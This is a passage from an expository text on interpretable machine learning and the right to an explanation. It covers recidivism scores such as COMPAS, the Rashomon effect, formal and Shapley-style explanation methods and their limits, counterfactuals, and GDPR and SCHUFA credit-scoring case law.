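which can be anything from zero to 70 per cent. A defendant whom COMPAS rates as high risk can't learn why from a rule list, even one that is just as accurate.

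### Should courts use only models that people can read?

Rudin argues that they should, and that the same goes for other high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is that a readable model often need not be less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful features, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, while reading the results and then repairing the data improved performance much more.

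Rudin also thinks judges can't combine a black box's score with what they know about the case. For example, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it. With a rule list, the judge would see at once that it was left out. Rudin blames the popularity of black boxes partly on money, since no company could charge much for three rules about age and prior offences. The final version of the paper, from 2019, proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well.

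"Equally well" is hard to define. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the Broward County experiment and got much the same result. People who received feedback were right 64 per cent of the time, COMPAS 65 per cent and a logistic regression 68 per cent. The study then tested groups in which reoffending was rarer. For violent crime in Broward County, COMPAS, the regression and a prediction that nobody would reoffend were all right 89 per cent of the time.

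Accuracy of this kind hides differences that matter when a court or probation office has to rank people. In data from a southwestern state, 9 per cent of offenders returned to prison. Lin and colleagues counted how many of them were in the half of the group that each method rated as riskiest. When people and models had fifteen facts about each offender, the results were:

| Who ranked the offenders | Share of reoffenders in the riskiest half |
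|---|---|
| People, without feedback | 58% |
| LSI-R, a standard risk checklist | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 80% |

The regression ranked people better with fifteen facts than with five, although the accuracy of its yes/no predictions hardly changed. A two-feature rule could therefore match COMPAS in Broward County and still be a poor choice elsewhere. This supports using more features but not a more complicated type of model, since the regression was linear and a court could print its weights on one page.

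Complex models clearly outperform simple ones in some fields. Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, and nobody has a short list of rules that labels photographs as well. In predicting which patients would return to hospital, boosted trees beat logistic regression. Caruana's additive model matched the boosted trees, but only with more than 4,000 graphs, so it is hard to call readable. The evidence so far strongly supports Rudin's case for criminal risk scores, partly supports it for hospital records, and gives it little support for images.

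People can also miss mistakes in a model they can read. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting one of its big mistakes. But a judge with the rule list could at least tell a defendant which rule had applied.

### Equally good models that disagree

The statistician Leo Breiman had described a further problem in 2001. An analyst who wants the best linear model with five features out of 30 has 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models may fit the data almost equally well while differing in which features appear to matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He also found it in decision trees, where removing 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases could produce a very different tree with nearly the same error.

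Rudin finds this encouraging, because if very many models are about equally accurate, a readable one has a good chance of being among them. That would explain why three rules could match COMPAS. The people being scored have less reason to welcome the existence of so many equally accurate models.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured how many people it affects. They took the most accurate linear classifier, h₀, and considered every rival h whose error was at most ε higher. They then calculated two numbers:

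- *ambiguity*, the share of people for whom at least one rival h gives a different prediction from h₀
- *discrepancy*, the largest share of people whose prediction changes if a single rival replaces h₀

In the COMPAS data, with ε at one percentage point, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was over 17 per cent. So a developer who gave up one point of accuracy could reverse the predictions for about one person in six, and the choice of model could change the prediction for nearly half of all defendants. The 44 per cent includes people whose predictions would change under only a few unusual models, so it overstates how many cases split the competing models almost evenly.

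All of these models were linear, so the problem affects simple models too. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reduced the same records to six yes/no features, which can distinguish only 64 kinds of defendant, and still generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions.

### Training that experts can watch but not predict

Developers training a neural network may not know which of the near-equal models they will get. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes the opacity of a finished model from the opacity of its training. Developers may be unable to predict the outcome of training even when they can record every step of it.

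In each step, the program adjusts every weight w slightly to reduce the error on the current example:

new w = old w − ε × (slope of the error as w changes)

Here ε is a small number that sets the step size. The slope also depends on the current values of the other weights, so each adjustment affects later ones. Stein and Raidl use a formula from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x), to illustrate how such loops can magnify small differences. After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.53, while 0.52 becomes 0.996.

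The evidence for networks is less dramatic. The method for drawing the starting weights at random matters more than their exact values. In one experiment, changing a setting in that method changed the error on new cases by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned its task with one method but not with a second. Stein and Raidl call these changes small but admit that this is debatable, and a new method does alter all the starting weights at once.

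The training data and their order matter too. Networks trained to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did better or worse on new shapes depending on whether they were trained on easy examples first, and for how long. In another case, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for people to see, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. They had designed the alteration to do this, so an accidental change would probably have much less effect.

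Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because a network that did not respond to its data and its own earlier steps would not be learning. But it affects some kinds of model less than others. The error of a logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, which the program reaches from any starting point, and CORELS proves that its rule list is the best one. Someone who repeats either method on the same data with the same settings should get an equally good model, usually the same one. This helps in court, where a defence expert may want to repeat the work.

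### Why this model and not another?

If Wisconsin replaced COMPAS with the rule list, a 19-year-old man with no prior offences would be in the high-risk group, but a 19-year-old woman with the same record would not. Unlike Loomis, he would know exactly why. He could then ask why the state chose a list that uses sex, when sex is an optional feature of the CORELS model in Rudin's comparison with COMPAS.

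Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) think questions like this could cause a crisis of justification. A faithful account of the model explains how it reached its decision, but not why the person should be subject to that model when an equally accurate one would have treated them better. The developer can't justify the choice by saying the model was the most accurate if several models tie. They also see an opportunity, because a developer with many equally accurate models can pick one that is fairer or easier to understand.

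This weakens part of the reasoning in Loomis. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex because it "promotes accuracy". If a model that leaves out sex predicts equally well, the state needs another reason to include it. The court's concern that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women may provide one. Two models with the same overall accuracy can distribute their errors differently, so the state would have to show the error rates for each sex under both models.

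If courts used whichever of the near-equal models was most favourable to each defendant, the state would flag only the people whom all the models flag, and would miss more of those who go on to reoffend. The state could instead fix a rule for choosing between models in advance, average the predictions of many models, or tell the judge when good models disagree about a defendant. Any of these would require developers to keep records of the alternative models. A court order that covered only the finished formula would not include those records.

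A proposed rule for US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply when a party offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert witness. The output would have to meet the standard that already applies to experts, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Under the ordinary rule-making calendar, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

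Even then it would not help someone in Loomis's position. He also argued that COMPAS would fail the federal test for scientific evidence, but the court declined to consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. They do not apply at sentencing in federal courts either. Under the proposed rule, a prosecutor would have to show that a program was reliable before using its output to convict someone at trial, but not before using a risk score to argue for a longer sentence.

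## Theorems and tests of explanation methods

A bank or a court may want to keep using a model that nobody can read and still give reasons for each decision. It can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, usually by running the model on altered versions of the case. These methods can find exact reasons quickly for some kinds of model. For other kinds, researchers have proved that finding exact reasons can take too long to be practical, and that some popular substitutes don't provide the information people use them to find.

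### Reasons that settle an outcome and changes that reverse it

A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the outcome. As long as those features keep their values, the outcome stays the same whatever the other features are. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can alter the outcome while the others stay as they are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define both for a model f and a case x. Let z be any other possible case and S a set of features:

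- S is a sufficient reason if f(S from x, the rest from z) = f(x) for every z
- S is a contrastive reason if f(S from z, the rest from x) ≠ f(x) for at least one z

Suppose a lender asks four yes/no questions: whether the applicant has a steady job, a clean payment record, savings and a guarantor. Its model approves the loan if

(job and record) or (savings and guarantor)

The model refuses an applicant who has a job but also has a bad record, no savings and no guarantor. The bad record isn't enough to explain the refusal, because the applicant would still get the loan with savings and a guarantor. A bad record combined with either no savings or no guarantor is enough, since each combination rules out both routes to approval. The smallest contrastive reasons are the record alone, or savings and the guarantor together.

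Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, someone could reverse the outcome without changing any of the features that are supposed to guarantee it.

The lender can truthfully give either of the two sufficient reasons, but neither is good advice. An applicant who hears "bad record and no guarantor" might find a guarantor, and the model would reject the application again because of the lack of savings.

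### One check per feature

This lender's model is monotonic, since a "yes" can only help. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use that property to find a sufficient reason quickly. Their method starts with every feature fixed and frees one at a time, giving each the value least favourable to the outcome ("yes", for a refusal). One check is enough each time a feature is freed, because if the model still refuses, it would also refuse with any other values for the freed features.

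| Feature to free | Job | Record | Savings | Guarantor | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | yes | no | no | no | refused | job stays free |
| Record | yes | yes | no | no | approved | record goes back to "no" |
| Savings | yes | no | yes | no | refused | savings stay free |
| Guarantor | yes | no | yes | yes | approved | guarantor goes back to "no" |

After four runs of the model, the method returns the record and the guarantor. If it went through the features in the opposite order, it would return the record and savings. With 30 features, it would need 30 runs.

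Marques-Silva and colleagues run the model twice per feature, once at the best values and once at the worst, because their models may have more than two outcomes. In their example, a student's grade depends on a weighted sum of quiz, exam and homework marks, or on the mark for an optional research project if that is higher. The rule is monotonic, but it isn't linear, because the project has no effect until its mark exceeds the sum. With eight runs, they establish that full marks in the quiz and the exam guarantee this student's A.

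Now suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new one also approves people who have savings but no job, perhaps because many such people in the old files were well-off pensioners. The table would look the same, and the method would still return the record and the guarantor as the reason. That reason would now be false, because someone with a bad record and no guarantor gets the loan if they have savings and no job. To discover this, a program has to try all four combinations of job and savings. If it had freed 20 features, there would be 1,048,576 combinations. Programs can often skip most of them, but no known program can do so in every case.

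*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption in computing such explanations. Photographs rarely satisfy it, because brightening a pixel may make one picture look more like a dog and another look less like one.

Many practitioners use faster methods that only sample the altered cases. One of them, Anchor, also returns a short list of features that supposedly settle the outcome. Marques-Silva and colleagues checked its answers on two monotonic models. Anchor's explanation had exceptions in 64.1 per cent of 39 bankruptcy cases and 18.8 per cent of 69 diabetes cases. Anchor looks for conditions that hold with high probability, so some exceptions are expected, but an applicant could easily mistake its answer for a guarantee. It was also slower than the exact method on these models, averaging 1,217 and 2,967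 runs, while the exact method averaged 24 and 16.

The exact method finds only one sufficient reason, but the diabetes cases had between five and six each on average. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that even for monotonic models, deciding whether a case has more than a given number of reasons can be very hard. A lender can therefore give an applicant one true reason quickly, but may not be able to promise that it has listed them all.

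### Which questions get out of hand

Linear models are easier still. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, use a model that predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether they like each of four stations. One listener's score is 2.56 above the cut-off. Changing each answer separately to its worst value would lower the score by 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49 respectively. If the last two answers are allowed to vary, the score falls by at most 2.49 and stays at least 0.07 above the cut-off, so the first two answers are enough to guarantee the prediction. To find the smallest sufficient reason in any linear model, a program sorts the features by this possible loss and lets them vary, starting with the smallest loss, for as long as the score is sure to stay above the cut-off.

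Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared several kinds of model in this way. In the table below, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no program can answer every such question that quickly if P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. The results are for models with yes/no features.

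| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these particular features settle it? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | easy | hard | harder |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | hard | easy | hard |

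"Harder" means that the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve ordinary hard problems of this kind instantly.

Networks do badly on every question, which fits the usual view that they are the hardest models to explain. The other two columns fit that view less well. People can follow a decision tree step by step, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason for its decision is hard. The reason must rule out every branch that ends in the opposite outcome, and since one fact may rule out several branches, the difficulty lies in choosing the fewest facts that together rule out all of them. If the lender will accept a reason that merely contains nothing superfluous, the task becomes easy, because a program can free one feature at a time and check whether the remaining facts still rule out those branches.

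Counting is hard for the linear model because a huge number of combinations can add up to more than the cut-off. In a tree, a program can just add up the branches. But Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can quickly estimate the count well for a linear model, though probably not for a network.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues studied trees and lists of if-then rules in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), and found that some explanations are hard to compute even when the whole model is visible. The rule list that matched COMPAS suggests why. Its last line, "otherwise, predict no arrest", applies only when all the earlier rules fail. For a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences, the clean record makes two of those rules fail, and either her age or her sex makes the third fail. This is easy to work out for three rules, but with 300 it becomes a puzzle like the one for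 trees. Ordyniak and colleagues also looked for conditions that make these problems manageable, such as a limit on the number of rules or on the size of the explanation.

Reading a tree can also produce a reason that is longer than necessary. Suppose the four-question lender writes its original rule as a tree that asks about the job, then the record, then savings. The refused applicant's path is "has a job, bad record, no savings", but the job played no part in the refusal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) argues that even supposedly readable models need a formal method to explain them, because a path can include arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions like this one.

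Marques-Silva also warns against treating "hard" as "impossible". Programs that solve logical puzzles routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and for random forests, exact explanations have been quicker to compute than approximate ones. The theorems concern the worst cases, and explanations may be much easier to compute for real models. Barceló and colleagues don't offer computing time as a measure of what people understand. A person might not grasp a reason with 40 features even if a computer found it quickly.

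### Models that vote, and reasons that usually hold

Banks and welfare offices often use boosted trees, which are harder to explain than single trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that every question in the table above becomes hard to answer for such collections. The questions stay hard even if each tree is small, but get easier if the number of trees is limited. By this result, the number of trees made Rotterdam's welfare model hard to explain, since it had 500 and none of them was large.

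When linear models vote, two models are enough to make every question hard. One might require that some weights add up to at least 100, and the other that they add up to at most 100. An applicant then gets both votes only if the total is exactly 100, and finding such a combination is a classic hard problem. This affects the proposal to combine many equally accurate models so that no single arbitrary choice decides a case. Averaging the raw scores of linear models produces another linear model, but letting them vote makes each decision much harder to explain.

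Reasons can be shorter if they allow some exceptions. A bank might want a set of features that preserves the outcome with, say, 95 per cent probability. Finding such a set is hard even for a single tree, because adding a true fact to the reason can lower the probability of the outcome. In the original four-question model, if all 16 possible applicants are equally likely, the chance of refusal is 56 per cent. Adding the fact that the applicant has a job lowers it to 38 per cent. A program that adds or removes one feature at a time therefore has no way to measure whether it is getting closer to such a set.

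Bassan and colleagues proved in 2026 that the difficulty goes away if the explanation covers the whole model instead of one person's outcome. They measure how often two cases that match on the chosen features get the same outcome, averaged over all cases. For the four-question model, the average is 51 per cent when no feature is fixed and 58 per cent when the job is fixed. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so a program can quickly find a set with no superfluous features for trees, and for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed set of records.

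This mainly helps a regulator who wants to know which features a model relies on overall. It helps a refused applicant less, because a set of features that usually determines the outcome for other people may not determine the applicant's.

### What an even split hides

Shapley values, one way for a lender to rank its reasons, give every feature a share of the outcome instead of finding a set that settles it. For n features, the share of feature i is

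φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the rest come from comparison cases. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Take a rule that needs two conditions at once, a job and a clean record, and outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Compare an applicant who meets both conditions with someone who meets neither. Adding the job first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The job's share is therefore

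½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½

and the record also gets ½. Three quite different rules give these shares:

| Rule | Share of job | Share of record | Output if the applicant loses the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if job and record | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Approve if job or record | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Score half a point for each | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Losing the job reduces the score to zero under the "and" rule, leaves it unchanged under the "or" rule and halves it under the third rule. Using a different comparison group can give the rules different shares. If half of the comparison applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, each condition's share becomes ⅜ under the "and" rule and ⅛ under the "or" rule. But a share of ⅜ doesn't by itself show that the applicant needs both conditions.

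The shares still add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the comparison group, as a lender needs. But they can mislead an applicant who reads a feature's share as a prediction of what will happen if that feature changes.

The difficulty of computing Shapley values doesn't follow the usual ranking of models either. Bassan and colleagues report that, when features are independent, the computation is easy for a decision tree but hard for a linear model's yes/no decision. The difficulty comes from the cut-off that turns the linear model's raw score into a decision. For the score itself, the computation is trivial, because each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

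### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

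The researchers then compared six methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for cases near the one being explained, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four start from the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as each feature changes. The researchers applied the methods to a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

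Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. It was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, which suggests that model complexity increases disagreement. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, a linear model might have weights of 5 and 1 and score a case whose two features have the values 1 and 10. The gradient ranks the first feature higher because its weight is larger. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value ranks the second higher, because its product is 10 and the first feature's is 5. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while the product measures the feature's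 contribution to the total. A data scientist who knows which of these they need can ignore the other.

Many practitioners apparently don't know what to do when explanation methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86 per cent of the responses, they described an arbitrary habit, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no solution. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

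A dishonest owner can also manipulate explanation methods to make a biased model look fair. Krishna and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others that shows this for methods such as LIME and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP. These methods test a model on artificial cases. In principle, an owner could build a model that recognises such cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. An auditor who tested the model only through the explanation method would miss the bias, so the audit needs real cases too.

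### Why a positive share may not mean "more is better"

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Shapley values and similar methods can fail even when everyone is honest. For example, two models that predict the chance of repayment from income alone might both give 0.6 to an applicant who earns $50,000 and average 0.4 over the comparison group. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so income, the only feature, gets +0.2 in both models. Yet near $50,000, one model's prediction may rise with income while the other's falls. The applicant can't tell from +0.2 which model the lender uses.

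The general theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The shares add up to the gap between the output for this case and the average output for the comparison cases.
- If the features don't interact, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.
- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some comparison cases lie outside the range the applicant is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with a few straight pieces elsewhere. Most neural networks qualify.

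Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the shares alone. Let p be the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model and q the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. Then

p + q ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The same holds for telling whether a model uses a feature at all, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. A share of zero doesn't prove that the marker has no effect.

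These guarantees cover the worst model in the class, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined a family of one-feature models too simple for the theorem to cover, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under their conditions, the share still had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight real datasets and compared each method's answers with what happened when they changed a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing.

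These methods still work for linear models, and the gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem's assumptions also exclude a model whose predictions are forced never to fall as income rises, but the direction of income's effect is then already known. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. The reporters who changed one trait at a time in Rotterdam's data used this approach.

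Correlated features also make explanation harder, even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own share of a prediction can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while giving shares to whole groups can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that largely duplicate each other, such as balance and credit use. Equally accurate models may rely on either one, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the lender switches between them. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models restores stability but leaves the ranking within each group of similar features incomplete. An applicant would then learn that their debts counted against them, but not which measure of debt counted most.

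### Can a counterfactual help somebody contest a decision?

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which do not divide the output among the features. If the smallest change that reverses a decision is the one that alters the fewest features, a counterfactual is the smallest contrastive reason. Finding it is therefore easy for a linear model or a tree and hard for a network. It is much easier to check than a sufficient reason, because one run of the model confirms that the change would have reversed the decision. The lender may still be unable to prove that no smaller change would have done so.

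Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as plan for the next one. European law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals mostly don't help them do so. An applicant who plans for next time accepts the decision and tries to change the facts, while one who contests it believes that the model has misjudged the facts as they are. A counterfactual describes how the model behaves on similar cases, which is only weak evidence of such a misjudgment.

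Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent for the $10,000 loan they requested and at 8 per cent for a loan of $11,000. If larger loans are riskier, at least one of these figures must be wrong, but it may be only the 8 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such an explanation, even combined with sound intuition, can reveal an error for this application or a similar one without giving the bank a reason to reverse this decision.

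They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards:

- equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant
- the file contains a wrong value, and correcting it changes the decision
- the model left out a fact that would overturn the decision, such as a signed contract for a better job

Disagreement between models may give too many people grounds to challenge a prediction. If every model that performed nearly as well counted, almost half of the defendants in the COMPAS data could challenge theirs. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to have equal support, so fewer people would have grounds, but a court might still face a very large number of successful challenges.

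Counterfactual explanations are more useful than their critics allow when an input value is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, knew that the answer to question 19 on his COMPAS form was wrong, but not whether the error affected his score. He needed to know what his score would have been with the right answer, which a counterfactual explanation could have given him. Such an explanation would have been much less useful to a prisoner who didn't know that the form contained an error, because the nearest change that lowers a score may involve a different question.

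Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, take a position between the two. They acknowledge that counterfactuals are easy to produce, don't require access to the model's internals, and use a kind of reasoning that children master between the ages of about five and twelve. But they agree that a single counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation, so they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

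Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, rejects post-hoc explanation altogether, because anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. This is a fair objection to LIME, which builds a second model to explain the first. It does not apply to a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed by running the model, or to a sufficient reason that a program has proved. Leonelli would instead have language models pass their findings to a separate network of stated probabilities, which experts can inspect before it makes any decision. He admits that the problem of translating between the two is still unsolved, so for now his proposal is a plan for future systems and does not help people whom existing ones have turned down.

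Huang and Grote's proposal comes closest to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, since it gives the applicant direct access to the model's behaviour. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how many extra runs of the model each applicant is allowed. An applicant who suspects one wrong entry needs only one, but an applicant who suspects that two entries count against them only in combination needs three, one for each entry alone and one for both together. A lender worried about people reconstructing its model could set the limit below three, which would leave applicants unable to detect such an interaction.

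## SCHUFA and the European right to an explanation

Whether rejected applicants can get an explanation of a model's decision depends on the law as well as on the model. Europe's leading cases on this concern credit scores, and many involve SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. Banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords consult it before they sign a contract. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, reports that SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people and that about 11,000 companies can use this data.

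SCHUFA predicts how likely somebody is to pay and sends the prediction to a company, such as a lender or landlord, which then decides whether to offer the loan or flat. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares what happened to rejected customers to a game of ping-pong. The bank blamed SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision.

### A regression kept secret

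SCHUFA is now replacing scores that date from 2016 and, according to Blasek (2025), use more than 250 criteria. People who asked how their score was calculated might learn the name of the method, such as logistic regression, but not which facts had affected the score or by how much.

A logistic regression that uses each of 250 criteria once consists of 250 weights and a constant. Anyone who had these numbers could have recalculated a score and changed one fact at a time to see the effect. Few people could have kept all the weights in mind, since those in the apartment-price experiments struggled with eight. But a computer could have picked out the handful that mattered for a given person, so most of the opacity seems to have come from secrecy. This is less certain because SCHUFA may have used different regressions for different groups of people. The weight of a criterion would then have depended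 on the group, which is a form of interaction.

In January 2014, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA had to tell people which of their data it used, but not how it weighted that data. According to the news report *Schufa*, the company kept the weighting secret to prevent manipulation, but its data protection authority and independent scientists knew the algorithm.

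In 2018, volunteers tried to get around the secrecy by donating copies of their own SCHUFA files to a project called OpenSCHUFA. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* (2018) lists press coverage of the project, including an analysis of 2,800 records and an article about people who became credit risks through no fault of their own. Comparing donated files can reveal a pattern but cannot recover the formula with any certainty.

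There was also more than one score to explain. In Blasek's example, the free copy of the file shows a basic score of 99.62 per cent. The paid version adds scores by industry, including 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail order. Someone turned down by a bank might therefore have been looking at a score the bank never used.

### What the GDPR promises

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

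- it is a decision about them
- it rests solely on automated processing of data
- it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way

Companies may still make such decisions if they need to for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

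Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask a company whether it makes automated decisions of this kind and, "at least in those cases", demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for them. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding.

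A credit bureau could argue that neither article applied to it because it made no decision. If a bank employee looked at the score before refusing the loan, the bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated.

### When the score is already the decision

The case that tested this argument, C-634/21, began when a bank refused a woman a loan. As *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers?* recounts, she asked SCHUFA about her data and received only the score and general information about how it calculated scores. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse, where SCHUFA is based, found that answer sufficient and declined to act. She sued the authority, and the Wiesbaden Administrative Court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

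On 7 December 2023, the EU court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA, which knows how the score was produced, would not have to explain it, while the bank would have to but normally doesn't have that information.

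The duty to explain thus depends on what the client does with the score, not on the model's structure. The same score from the same regression can be a decision at an online shop that rejects everybody below a cut-off, and one piece of evidence at a bank that also examines income. SCHUFA could therefore reply in 2023 that most of its clients would not need to change their processes, according to *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness*.

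The woman's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, she could now demand meaningful information from SCHUFA about the logic behind its scoring. The EU court had not yet said what that information must contain.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

That question came up in Austria, where a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances too weak. In 2019, an Austrian court held that the bureau owed the customer more information about the logic behind the assessment. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then found that the bureau had already done enough, though the bureau had sent nothing new. The information it had sent earlier suggested that the customer was a particularly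 good risk, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

The Vienna Administrative Court referred the dispute to the EU court on 11 February 2022 as case C-203/22. Austria's federal administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, suspended a separate complaint about a credit bureau's incomplete reply until the EU court ruled.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the EU court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access. Its purpose is to let people use their rights under Article 22, above all the right to contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding how it was reached.

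A company cannot meet this standard by disclosing a complex formula or describing every step of the computation in detail. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, such disclosure ends secrecy but leaves the model inscrutable. The court asks companies to deal with both problems, and it made no exception for models that are hard to explain. US lenders may name a factor without saying how it affected the decision, but a European credit bureau must give some explanation of how it used the data.

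The judges also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Companies can produce one for almost any model, but critics doubt that it helps people contest a decision.

The judgment leaves another problem unsolved. A bureau knows how the score would change if the customer's details were different, but the phone company sets the cut-off. Dun & Bradstreet could tell the customer how much a longer time at the same address would have raised the score, and the customer might still not know whether that would have been enough to get the contract.

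The court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges found this incompatible with the GDPR. The protective orders that Rebecca Wexler recommends for criminal trials would let the defendant's side study the program, whereas under the EU procedure the judge or the authority may be the only one who ever sees the disputed part, and so needs enough expertise to notice if something is wrong with it.

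### Twelve criteria that add up to 999

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. Each of its twelve criteria is worth a published number of points, and the total falls between 100 and 999. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks and points out that consumers and companies now see the same number. It is structured like the scorecards US lenders use, except that SCHUFA publishes it.

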